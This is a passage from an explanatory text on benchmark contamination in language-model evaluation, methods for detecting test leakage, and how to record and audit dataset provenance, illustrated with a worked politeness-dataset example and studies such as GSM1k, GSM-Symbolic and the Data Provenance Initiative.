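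In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced much of the ImageNet drop to how Recht and colleagues had selected the new pictures. They compare the problem to searching a pile of fair coins for matches to trick coins that always land heads. If a researcher flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time and appear to match. ImageNet's makers had already removed pictures that people found hard to recognise, but nobody had done this for the new Flickr pictures, so a Flickr picture that nine out of ten workers accepted was more likely to have scored that high by chance than an ImageNet picture with the same result.

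In their simplified model, if *n* workers judge each picture, only a share

*n* / (*n* + α + β)

of the new set resembles the original, and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. (α and β describe how acceptance rates vary in that pool.) If α and β are both 2, the share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with forty. Engstrom and colleagues had forty workers judge each picture again, and the workers accepted 85.2% of the old pictures on average but only 80.7% of the new ones. After correcting for this, the researchers could not explain about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop. Tuning might account for some of those 3.6 points, but this is a small effect for almost a decade of competition.

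These results are reassuring about image classifiers of that period, but language models may have trained on the test itself. The classifiers trained on a fixed set of pictures that was separate from the test, so the test could influence them only through researchers' choices. Recht and colleagues suggest that the fixed training set may also have helped to prevent overfitting, because it limited how much the models could differ. Language-model developers each collect their own text, much of it from the web, where test questions often appear with their answers. One model may therefore have trained on a test when another hasn't, which can change their ranking as well as their scores.

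### New problems and altered problems

The best-known attempts to measure the damage to language models use GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that has been public since 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems of the same kind that people wrote without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and aimed for a set number of solution steps. A second person then solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. That reduced 2,108 problems to 1,419, and an audit left 1,375. Finally, the researchers dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

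If GSM1k were harder than GSM8K, lower scores on it would not show that models had trained on GSM8K problems. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, other people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets, but they were probably too weak at mathematics for this to be strong evidence that the sets are equally difficult.

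The largest drops on GSM1k were 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on it at almost every size, while the GPT, Gemini and Claude models showed little or no drop. For a model that is right about 70% of the time, chance can produce a difference of up to 3.6 points between two sets of this size. A drop of two or three points in one model could therefore be chance, but the same drop throughout a family is harder to explain that way. Even the models with large drops could solve some of the new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of them.

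Zhang and colleagues also tested some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard, and many did much worse on GSM1k. This suggests tuning to a shared test may be a bigger problem for language models than it was for image classifiers, although we can't tell from GSM1k results whether tuning or contamination is responsible.

A model that has memorised a dataset's problems should do worse on altered versions of them. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, adding conditions that kept the answers sensible, such as whole numbers of people. They made 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models. For 21 of the models, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the range of scores on the altered sets. Scores fell less when only the names changed than when the numbers changed.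 Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that contamination might explain the drop, and also that language models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

The paper also treated the variation between versions as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores across the 50 sets differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by around 15. But each set has only 100 questions. A model with an 80% chance of solving each question would typically show a gap of about 18 points between its best and worst sets, so chance alone could explain gaps of 12 or 15 points. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* also criticised the paper's statistics.

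The figure of 21 out of 25 is less impressive than it looks, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those happen to be slightly easier than the altered versions, nearly every model will do better on them. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found a reason why they might be easier, which is that the altered problems tend to contain larger numbers. They retested 20 of the open models and fitted this equation to each one's answers:

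log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *bV* + *c*γ + *u*

Here *V* is 1 for an altered problem and 0 for an original, *u* is the difficulty of the template, and γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the problem. For example, γ is about 3.4 for a problem containing 44 and 58, and about 5.4 for one containing 440 and 580. If *b* is clearly below zero, the model does worse on altered problems than on originals with equally large numbers.

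Without the γ term, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change, and the size of the numbers accounted for half of those cases. Długosz and colleagues then tried alternative formats, rewording the prompt or asking for a short program instead of a written solution. For five of the eight models, the change was not significant in any of these formats. The other models may still have lost some accuracy, because 100 original problems are too few to detect a small drop.

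| Family | New problems (GSM1k) | Altered problems (GSM-Symbolic) | Significant change in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | Drops in almost every model | Larger drops for Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 | Phi-2, Phi-3.5-mini |
| Mistral | Drops in almost every model, but not Mistral Large | Larger drop for Mathstral-7B | Mathstral-7B, Mistral-7B-Instruct |
| Gemma | The same pattern, but weaker | Larger drop for Gemma2-9B | Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B-it, Gemma-2-9B |
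| Llama | Drops in some models | Negligible for Llama3-8B | Llama-3-8B |
| GPT | Little or none | Negligible for GPT-4o | Not retested |
| Gemini and Claude | Little or none | Not tested | Not retested |

The two studies broadly agree about Phi, Mistral and Gemma. Because one used new problems and the other altered existing ones, their agreement is better evidence than either study alone. Zhang and colleagues think that stronger models can solve new problems even if they have trained on the old ones. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and it seems unlikely that the company kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone.

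Newer results are harder to interpret. Mirzadeh and colleagues had also added irrelevant remarks to problems, such as a note that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average, and many models subtracted the five. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by over 65%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated this kind of test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It reproduced the original result, but the effect shrank drastically once the researchers removed problems in which the added remark might reasonably affect the answer. *GSM-SEM* (2026) changes the people, objects and facts in a problem while keeping the calculation the same, and reports an average drop of about 28% for 14 models in its strictest setting. Nobody relabels the new versions it generates on every run, so some of that drop may come from faulty problems.

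By June 2024, the top models scored above 95% on GSM8K, so small differences in its scores are now of little use for comparing the strongest models. Contamination matters more on benchmarks where those models still have substantial room to improve. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in 2026 partly because it found signs of contamination.

### Looking for test items in the training data

If a developer has published a model's training data, anyone can search it for n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) that also appear in the test. Developers often use the same check to remove test items from the data before training. Short n-grams produce many false alarms, long ones miss lightly edited copies, and neither finds translations. A search for the politeness corpus might find thousands of its requests simply because the training data include Stack Exchange. The researcher would have to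 search for the file of scores as well to find out whether the training data also include the labels.

When the training data are secret, researchers have to rely on the model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the GSM8K test, using

(1/*c*) Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

where *x*ᵢ is the *i*th token of the text and *c* is the number of characters. Text from the training data tends to score higher. Models that found GSM8K more probable also tended to lose more on GSM1k, but the relationship was loose. (The paper gives 0.36 both as the correlation and as its square.) Math-Shepherd, one of the models with the largest drops, found the test fairly improbable. The Llemma models found it probable but lost little, and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the published training data. So a little contamination needn't raise a score, and a model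 can be overfitted to a test without having seen it, for instance because its developers collected similar problems or picked the version that scored best.

A completion test gives the model the first half of an item and checks whether it writes the second half word for word. A match is persuasive evidence that the model trained on the item if the text is long and unusual. It is much weaker evidence for a request like "Could you check the date?", which a model might complete correctly by chance. A model that doesn't reproduce the text may still have learned from it.

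An ordering test uses the fact that most datasets have no natural order. The researcher puts the items in their published order, then in *m* random orders, and measures how probable the model finds each version. If *k* of the random orders are at least as probable as the published one, the chance of a result this extreme without contamination is

(*k* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

One test for whether a model has trained on a dataset compares the probability the model gives the items in their published order with the probability it gives them in random orders. If the published order is more probable than all of 99 random orders, the chance of that result for a model that never saw the dataset is 1%. But the test needs access to the model's probabilities, and it can miss a dataset that reached the training data in pieces or in another order. It also can't show which items the model saw.

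Some dataset makers add a canary, a long random string that nobody would write by accident, to every file. Developers can then filter any document that contains it out of their training data, and a model that can reproduce the string has almost certainly been trained on it. The canary fails if somebody copies the questions to another website without it. The string can also appear on a page that only discusses the dataset, so reproducing it doesn't prove that the model was trained on the questions.

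Researchers can also compare a model's scores on items written before and after its training data cutoff. For example, the politeness researcher could test a model on Stack Exchange requests from both periods. Newer requests may be harder to judge for other reasons, so she should also test an older model that can't have seen either group. If the new model scores 6 points higher on the earlier requests and the old model scores 4 points higher on them, contamination explains at most about 2 of the 6 points. But developers' stated cutoff dates can be vague, and a later stage of training may add newer text.

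### Reasoning circuits and recall circuits

Northeastern University warns students that test items from a model's training data measure memorisation instead of understanding. In interpretability experiments, such items can lead a researcher to identify the wrong mechanism. Suppose a model answers 96 when asked how many rolls a baker has on 12 trays of 8. It may have multiplied the numbers, or it may have recognised the question and recalled the answer. If the researcher switches off components until the answer changes, she could find the ones that recognise the question and mistake them for a multiplication circuit.

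She can check this with templates like those in GSM-Symbolic, by changing 12 trays to 13 and seeing whether the model answers 104. Even if it does, the model might recall the original answer and calculate the new one, so she should also check that the same components matter for both.

Researchers often keep only the items a model gets right, which raises the share of memorised items in the dataset. If a model has memorised 30 out of 100 problems and can solve half of the others, the researcher will keep 65 problems, and the memorised ones will make up 46% of the data instead of 30%.

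Contamination can also give a probe a surface cue. If the polite requests come from the 2013 corpus and the blunt ones are new, the probe may learn to tell familiar from unfamiliar text. Using sources of the same age for both groups reduces the risk.

Contamination hardly matters for some experiments. A researcher who studies how a model recalls facts needs facts that the model saw in training. Contamination is also less of a problem when two interpretability methods use the same activations, as in the comparison of sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes. A model trained on the politeness requests without their scores cannot recall the labels.

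### Private and refreshed tests

The most obvious remedy is to keep the test private. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k except for 50 examples, and promised to release the rest by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. They still had to send the problems to companies to test the companies' models, so they held back a few extra problems in case the others leaked.

Governments have begun to offer private testing too. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, or AITE. Under its road map (NIST, 2026), outside organisations can submit datasets that nobody else can access, or models to be tested on those datasets. NIST runs the tests, then publishes each model's scores with a measure of uncertainty. Participation is voluntary.

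AITE began with one model's results on three tests, which NIST's *AITE Overview* describes. In all three, the model receives text and images and answers in text.

| Subject | Number of trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public-safety events in imagery | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

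NIST plans to add language tasks and eventually hundreds of tests. For now, its *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on other tasks. NIST protects the submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material.

Outsiders can't search a private test for faults the way Alex Turner searched TruthfulQA. Readers have to trust the organisation that holds the test to find the mistakes, and FrontierMath had many. Private tests also don't suit interpretability very well. A score from AITE doesn't let anyone examine the activations behind it, and researchers with access to a model's activations usually can't get the private questions. Publishing a random sample of the items would help readers judge the test, as would letting an independent reviewer check the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

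Test makers can instead publish dated items, so that evaluators can choose those written after a model's training data end. Everyone can inspect the items, but each new model needs newer ones. Test makers can also generate a fresh version for every test, as *GSM-SEM* does. Zhang and colleagues object that changing the numbers in old problems covers only a tiny part of the range of possible problems. As with the rebuilt ImageNet, a lower score on a refreshed test may only mean that the new items are harder. Running some older models on both versions helps measure the change in difficulty.

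### How to measure the wear

Recht and colleagues describe a design that would avoid the problem of matching difficulty. A dataset's makers would collect one large set of items, split it at random, publish one half and hide the other for several years. Recht and colleagues didn't know of any such split for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

Splitting the items into three parts would be better for language models. The dataset's makers would publish the first part. They would keep the second part private but let anyone submit a model and see its score. Teams could then tune their models to the second part without reading its questions. The makers would rarely use the third part and would keep its scores private. A growing gap between scores on the second and third parts would measure tuning to the second part. A growing gap between the first and second would mostly measure contamination, although publishing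 questions also makes it easier to tune to them.

One part may turn out slightly easier by chance, so the researchers should compare each new model with older models whose training ended before publication. If *P* is the score on the published part and *H* is the score on either hidden part, the wear is

(*P* − *H*) for the new model − (*P* − *H*) for the older models

The researchers could repeat this every six months and plot the results. They would need about 3,000 items in each part to detect a two-point gap with any confidence. They would also have to run the models on their own computers or trust the developers not to keep the questions. How quickly a dataset becomes unreliable probably depends on how popular it is and whether its answers are online, so one experiment on arithmetic wouldn't establish the rate for a politeness dataset.

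## How to record where data came from

A provenance record should let a stranger judge or repeat a result without contacting the researcher. Its length depends on how the researcher obtained the data. A few lines are enough for a public dataset used unchanged, but a dataset of sentences written by a language model needs several files.

### What to record for each kind of dataset

A dataset's name is often not enough to identify the data. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examine a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH. They trace it to a score that the company Artificial Analysis reported for one part of MATH-500, a smaller benchmark in the same family. They therefore file each score under a path that gives the benchmark family, any larger collection that includes the benchmark, the benchmark itself, the split (the part of the data used) and the metric.

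For an existing dataset, the researcher should record the exact version and split, along with a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, so two people with the same hash almost certainly have the same file. If both politeness studies had published hashes, readers could tell whether the missing request reflects a different file or a miscount. If the researcher runs only some of the items, she should list them. Such lists would have helped readers compare the partial runs of SWE-bench Verified.

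A researcher should also record where she downloaded the file, because copies can lose information. In *Building Better Datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024), a creator of TweetEval, a collection of tests built from earlier Twitter datasets, says that somebody else uploaded it to the data-sharing site Hugging Face and that the credit to the original creators disappeared. Readers need the licence to know whether they may republish the data or an edited version, and the original purpose to judge whether the data fit the new use. One dataset in the study contained product reviews and was meant for research on recommendation systems, but other researchers used it to study sentiment.

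For an adapted dataset, she should also list every operation in order, with its exact rule and the number of items before and after. The order can change the result. For example, if she drops every request on which the raters disagreed and then has new raters check the rest, the new raters never see the disputed requests. If the new raters check all the requests first, they may settle some of the disputes, and those requests stay in the dataset.

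The record should include the filtering rule itself, because filters often remove or keep more than their makers intended. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, was filtered with a program written to keep hard examples. One of its creators told Orr and Crawford that the program also favoured faulty examples, since those tend to be hard too. If examples were relabelled, the record should include who the new raters were, what instructions they had, whether they saw the old labels and how often they agreed. The old labels should stay in the file.

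A researcher who constructs a dataset with a model should record the model and its exact version, the date, every prompt, and the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. She should also save the random seeds, the numbers that start each random process. She has to publish the generated sentences too, because companies change and withdraw their models, so she may never get the same sentences again. Other researchers can use the recorded settings to generate a new batch of the same kind and check whether the finding holds.

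A researcher should keep the sentences she rejects and record why she rejected each one, so that others can check whether a probe also works on those sentences.

#### Extra fields for interpretability

An interpretability researcher also has to record the exact model, layer and token position (such as the last token of each text) that her activations came from. A reader who knows the position can check it for surface cues. For example, many of the ChatGPT texts in one of the 113 datasets used to test sparse autoencoders end with a full stop.

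She should also state which items she used to train the probe, which to choose the layer and settings, and which to compute the reported score. Suppose a model has 40 layers, a probe on any of them has a true accuracy of 70%, and she tests all 40 probes on the same 380 items. If the probes' errors were independent, the best one would score about 75% by luck. Neighbouring layers usually have similar activations, so the real inflation would be smaller, but readers can't estimate it without knowing how she chose the layer.

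### A worked record

Suppose the politeness researcher draws 2,000 requests from the Wikipedia part of the 2013 corpus, half from the top-rated quarter and half from the bottom quarter. She keeps only the second sentence of each request, which is the question. She then removes 300 sentences, relabels 120 and adds 200 that a language model wrote. The counts in this example are invented.

| Step | Rule | Who or what did it | Items afterwards (polite / impolite) | Question a reader can answer |
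|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Select | Second sentence of 2,000 requests, drawn at random with a saved seed | A script, using a corpus file with a stated version, hash and licence | 2,000 (1,000 / 1,000) | Can I obtain the same sentences, and may I republish them? |
| 2. Filter | Remove sentences of more than 20 words | The script | 1,700 (810 / 890) | Does the finding apply to long requests? |
| 3. Relabel | Rate again the 120 sentences whose missing first sentence contained thanks or an apology | Three raters, who saw only the question and not the old label; majority vote; 31 labels changed | 1,700 (791 / 909) | Do the labels describe the text that the model reads? |
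| 4. Add | Reword 200 of the sentences to reverse their politeness | A named model version with saved prompts, seeds and settings; two reviewers rejected 60 of 260 | 1,900 (950 / 950) | Could the generator's style give away the label? |

The third step was necessary because the original crowd workers had rated both sentences together, so a blunt question may have earned a high rating because of the apology before it. The new raters changed 26% of the 120 labels they checked. She had picked the sentences most likely to be affected, so this isn't an estimate for the other 1,580, but a reader might reasonably want her to check a random sample of those.

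The counts for each label reveal a problem with the fourth step. The filter and the new ratings had left too few polite sentences, so the researcher made up the numbers with synthetic ones. As a result, 159 of the 950 polite sentences are synthetic, compared with 41 of the 950 impolite ones. A probe that detected only the generator's style would have an accuracy of

(1 + 159/950 − 41/950) / 2 ≈ 56%

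This is a small advantage over guessing, but it is unrelated to politeness. If she had published only the final totals, the dataset would have looked perfectly balanced.

The record also needs a row for every item. Three of the 1,900 might look like this.

| Item | Parent | Sentence | Previous label | Final label | Last step that changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W-0412 | Corpus request 1873 | Can't you check the date? | Impolite | Impolite | 1 |
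| W-0958 | Corpus request 3051 | Why did you remove it? | Polite | Impolite | 3 |
| S-0017 | W-0412 | Could you check the date? | None | Polite | 4 |

With these rows, anyone can remove the synthetic sentences and test the probe on the other 1,700. If its accuracy drops, the synthetic sentences may have been inflating the score. A reader can also restore the 31 old labels to see how much the relabelling affected the result. If somebody finds a fault in corpus request 1873, the parent column shows that S-0017 may have the same fault.

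The parent column also helps with splitting the data. Garasto points out that all samples from one patient in a medical dataset should go into the same part, because otherwise the test may overstate how well a model handles new patients. A sentence and its rewording are related in much the same way. Putting 80% of the items in the training set at random would separate about 64 of the 200 pairs (32%), so the researcher should assign each pair as a unit.

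She would add that the probe read one model's activations at a stated layer, on the question mark that ends each sentence. She might use 1,140 items to train the probe, 380 to choose the layer and 380 for the reported score, and note in each item's row which set it belongs to. A reader can then check that no pair was split between sets and that the final 380 items were not used to choose the layer.

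### The main formats

Researchers don't have to invent a layout for all this, although no common format covers the whole of the example.

Gebru and colleagues' *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), the best-known documentation format, is a questionnaire about a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The politeness researcher could use it to explain why she made the dataset and what nobody should use it for. The answers are free text about the dataset as a whole, so a complete datasheet may still not identify the parent of S-0017. The questionnaire also has no dedicated questions about prompts or sampling settings.

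Bender and Friedman's data statements (2018) are for language data and concentrate on people. They describe the speakers, the annotators, the language variety and the situation in which people produced the text. Here, a data statement would record where the first raters lived and what setting they had to imagine, which matters a great deal for the meaning of "polite". When a dataset comes from an older one, its makers are supposed to attach the older data statement too. But data statements weren't designed to identify exact files or log each edit.

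Croissant is a machine-readable format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files, their hashes, the licence, the version and the meaning of each column, so that a program can find and load the data. It could describe the parent column in the example. The core format is much more useful for checking that two people have the same file than for explaining why 31 labels changed. An extension adds fields for how people collected and labelled the data.

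Benchmark cards describe how a benchmark's makers built it, where the items came from, how scoring works, the splits and the known limitations. They don't describe particular models or record how an evaluator ran them.

*Eval Factsheets* covers more of the evaluation itself. Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, set out 27 questions in five sections:

- basic information, including who made the evaluation, when and for what purpose;
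- what it evaluates;
- how its makers structured it, including the sources of the inputs and of the reference answers, the size and the splits;
- how it works, including who or what judges the responses and how much access to the model it needs;
- quality and reliability, including baselines, checks on validity and known limitations.

The factsheet by Bordes and colleagues distinguishes existing, newly made, synthetic and crowdsourced inputs, and records the source of the reference answers separately. The separate record is useful because a model's advantage on a test it helped create seems to come mainly from having supplied the answers. Bordes and colleagues intend the factsheet to refer to a datasheet for details of the data. An interpretability researcher could use the factsheet to record that an experiment needs access to a model's internal representations, but it has no specific place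 for layers or token positions.

Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards system combines information about a benchmark with models' results on it. It shows which settings are missing and whether a score came from the model's developer or someone else, so it is most useful for comparing published scores. The politeness researcher would still need her item file, and probably a short datasheet.

### NIST's draft guidance

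NIST published AI 800-2, a first draft of guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models and AI agents, on January 30, 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft as preliminary and voluntary, and divides the practices into three groups: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

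Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft, says that under the first group, evaluators should define clear objectives and choose benchmarks that meet them. It argues that accuracy is not enough as an objective and urges NIST to give reliability more weight. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language blog post, reports that the draft stresses documenting a model's run settings, such as its temperature and allowed reasoning effort. The post also mentions limits on an agent's resources, such as 500,000 weighted tokens, and canary strings for detecting contamination.

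Reporting these settings would be useful because two teams can get different scores from the same model and the same questions. But the settings describe only the test run, not who wrote the questions or corrected the labels. A researcher who adapts or builds a dataset would need to record that separately.

NIST doesn't appear to have finalised the draft as of early October 2026. The comment period closed on March 31, and in July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the initial public draft in its guidance. The centre responsible for AI 800-2 has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports.

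### How often people keep records

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 public datasets that were on Hugging Face in March 2023. Hugging Face provides a template for documenting a dataset in a "dataset card", but only 30.9% of the datasets had a card with anything in it. However, those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads.

Popular datasets also had fuller cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had something in all five main sections, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. This may be because good documentation attracts users, because popular datasets have more people willing to document them, or both. Yang and colleagues counted a section as complete if it had the right heading and some content, so a card with all five sections could still lack detail. The section on social impact, biases and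 limitations made up only 2.1% of the text in the top 100 datasets' cards.

Dataset documentation often omits where the data came from. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 dataset cards from the same site. About two-thirds described the dataset and its structure at least partly, but only 17% documented how it was created and only 18% identified who produced the source data. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found little difference between four popular repositories. Very few datasets on any of them were more than half documented.

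Records of language-model evaluations look even worse. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. They usually omitted both the temperature and the maximum response length. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On these pairs, outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the settings on average and developers supplied none.

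The median benchmark had three of its 28 fields filled in (10.7%). This figure probably exaggerates the problem. Reuel and colleagues had matching benchmark cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark almost certainly had no card. Its makers may have described it well in a paper that the system hadn't processed. Even so, a reader who relied on the collected record would have learned very little about the benchmark.

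Missing settings matter most when results conflict. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases where they could compare different organisations' results on the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold the researchers used. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for the number of questions. But without the settings, readers can't tell whether a difference came from chance, a different prompt or a different version of the data.

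### Why dataset makers leave things out

Orr and Crawford contacted 47 people who had made prominent datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, and interviewed the 18 who agreed, between July and September 2022. Some felt that peer review discouraged them from being open about limitations. Zamir, who worked on UCF101 and Taskonomy, expected more rejections because reviewers "would just look at limitations and copy-paste into a review".

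This is evidence that some dataset makers believe franker papers fare worse. Orr and Crawford didn't test whether they do, but the belief alone could lead makers to leave faults out of the record. Zamir still thought makers should discuss limitations explicitly, even if only after publication. He also suggested adding notices to download pages when someone finds a new fault or releases a better dataset.

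Good records also help the people who keep them, as the interviews showed. The Words in Context team, which built a test of word meaning, had to start again after a good deal of work and found it hard to recreate what they had done. The WorldStrat team, which worked with satellite images, had written code that could rebuild its whole dataset, so it could fix an error by correcting the code and running it again. One member said this had rescued them several times.

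The dataset makers encouraged other researchers to build datasets that suit their needs rather than rely on what is already online, which is nearly the opposite of the usual rule of thumb. People who have built successful datasets may be unusually optimistic about building another, and the sample didn't include researchers who tried and gave up. The dataset makers' experience still shows that reuse can take more work than expected. For Words in Context, the researchers assumed that starting from existing resources would make the job easier, but they ran into difficulties they hadn't foreseen.

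### Forms or automatic records

People usually object that long documentation forms take time, and that those who see them as a chore fill them in badly. Reuel and colleagues make a similar argument, that forms and checklists duplicate work and have had little uptake. Knowledge of a dataset's history may also be spread across several people, so the person who completes the form at the end may not know why somebody else removed 300 items a year earlier.

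Even people who care about documentation make mistakes when filling in factsheets. In their sample factsheet for ImageNet, Bordes and colleagues give the size as 14 million images, but the splits they list add up to 1.35 million. The larger number is for the full collection, and the splits are for the subset used in an annual competition. Their factsheet for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, describes it both as 80 questions and as a continuous arena with periodic updates. The arena is a separate project, which the same factsheet lists as a similar benchmark.

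Reuel and colleagues propose using software to gather the information instead. Their system draws on existing databases of results and on benchmark cards that a language model compiles from papers and web pages, with a check for factual consistency. This can cover thousands of models without anyone filling in another form. But software can't recover a filter that nobody mentioned in print. The system deliberately leaves out most decisions that don't appear in published material, such as pilot runs, though readers would often most like to know about those.

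A better way to capture these details is to have the program that builds the dataset record them as it runs. In the worked example, the script could save the hash of the source file, each rule, the counts before and after it, the prompts and seeds, and the parent of every item. Setting this up might take an afternoon, but repeating it would then take almost no effort. When the researcher changed the filter from 20 words to 25, the script would update the counts, which she might forget to do on a form. The record would also include the prompts she abandoned, unless she deleted them before publishing.

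She has to write down herself why she chose 20 words, who the raters were, what "polite" was supposed to mean and when the data would be misleading. This should take about a page if the script records the counts and version numbers. Dividing the work this way seems better than relying on either method alone. Somebody still has to check the record, since a script can accurately log a faulty rule.

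Conferences could help by asking for the automatic log along with the written page. Several of the dataset makers Orr and Crawford interviewed had used datasheets and praised NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, for making datasheets part of its process. Requiring logs from everyone might also reduce the penalty Zamir feared, because reviewers would see the rejected items and changed labels for every dataset, including those whose makers would rather not mention them.

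## How to audit provenance

Auditing a provenance record means checking that it is complete and true, while auditing the data means checking that they match the record. Suppose the politeness researcher publishes her 1,900 sentences and states in the record that the corpus licence permits republication and that she removed every sentence of more than 20 words. To check the first claim, an auditor has to find out what the makers of the corpus allowed, but he can check the second with just her file and a program that counts words. A dataset can pass one audit and fail the other. It may have many wrong labels despite an honest, complete record, or it may be carefully labelled but have no record.

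### Tracing datasets by hand

The best-known audit of records comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of machine-learning researchers and legal experts. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a language model to follow instructions. The researchers left out datasets related to common benchmarks such as MMLU, so the figures describe training data. But many of the datasets are for question answering or classification, and evaluators and probe researchers also reuse datasets of these kinds.

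Several people may repackage a dataset before it reaches a collection, sometimes under a new licence, so the researchers traced datasets back from the collection. Volunteers read about 500 papers to find where the text came from. For the licences, they followed these steps:

1. They gathered every licence listed for the dataset on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, in its paper and in the collection.
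2. They looked for a licence that the makers had given to the data, as opposed to the accompanying code.
3. They recorded its type, or "unspecified" if they found none.
4. They noted whether it allowed commercial use, required credit, or required derived datasets to keep the same terms. If a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest.

They then compared their results with what the three sites listed. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how many licences each site put in the wrong category of permitted use.

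| Site | Datasets with no licence listed | Datasets with a licence listed | Listed licences in the wrong category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1,339 (72%) | 519 | 170 (33%) |
| Hugging Face | 1,289 (69%) | 569 | 309 (54%) |
| Papers with Code | 1,299 (70%) | 559 | 81 (14%) |

The researchers searched for licences but found none for 31% of the datasets. Many of the wrong entries seem to have come from contributors who assumed that the licence on a project's code also covered its data. The journal version, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2024), reports error rates of more than 50% on popular hosting sites, but in the 2023 counts only Hugging Face has a rate that high.

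A wrong licence doesn't change a probe's accuracy. But a licence is one of the easier parts of a record to check, so there is little reason to expect hosting sites to be more accurate about who labelled the data or what a filter removed than about licences.

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the Initiative's audit to speech and video. It covered 3,916 datasets and also examined the terms attached to their sources, such as a website's rules or the conditions for using a language model's output. Only 25% of the text datasets had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% of the text, measured by length, came with a non-commercial restriction from at least one source. For speech, the figures were 33% of datasets and 78% of hours, and for video, 32% and 99%. An auditor who checks only a dataset's own licence would miss most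 of these source restrictions. However, measuring by length gives a few very large datasets most of the weight, and lawyers disagree about whether some of these terms bind people who only download the data.

Records also lose information after a dataset is published. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. This isn't the share of datasets or models with a missing licence, because many chains start from the same few datasets. Permissive licences were kept through to the application 95.1% of the time, but every type of licence that imposed real conditions was kept less than 7% of the time. For example, one popular model for comparing sentences has a licence that allows almost any use, although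 nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three require anything derived from them to keep the same terms.

### Scoring whole benchmarks

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria for good practice, which they drew from published work and interviews with more than 20 people, including policymakers and developers. Sixteen of the benchmarks were for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and eight were for other kinds of AI. At least two of the researchers marked each benchmark on every criterion, giving 15 points for fully meeting it, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it and 0 for ignoring it, and then agreed on a final score.

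| Stage | Example of a criterion | Average score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The makers define what they are testing | 10.8 |
| Documentation | They describe how they collected the data | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | Users can report faults | 9.6 |
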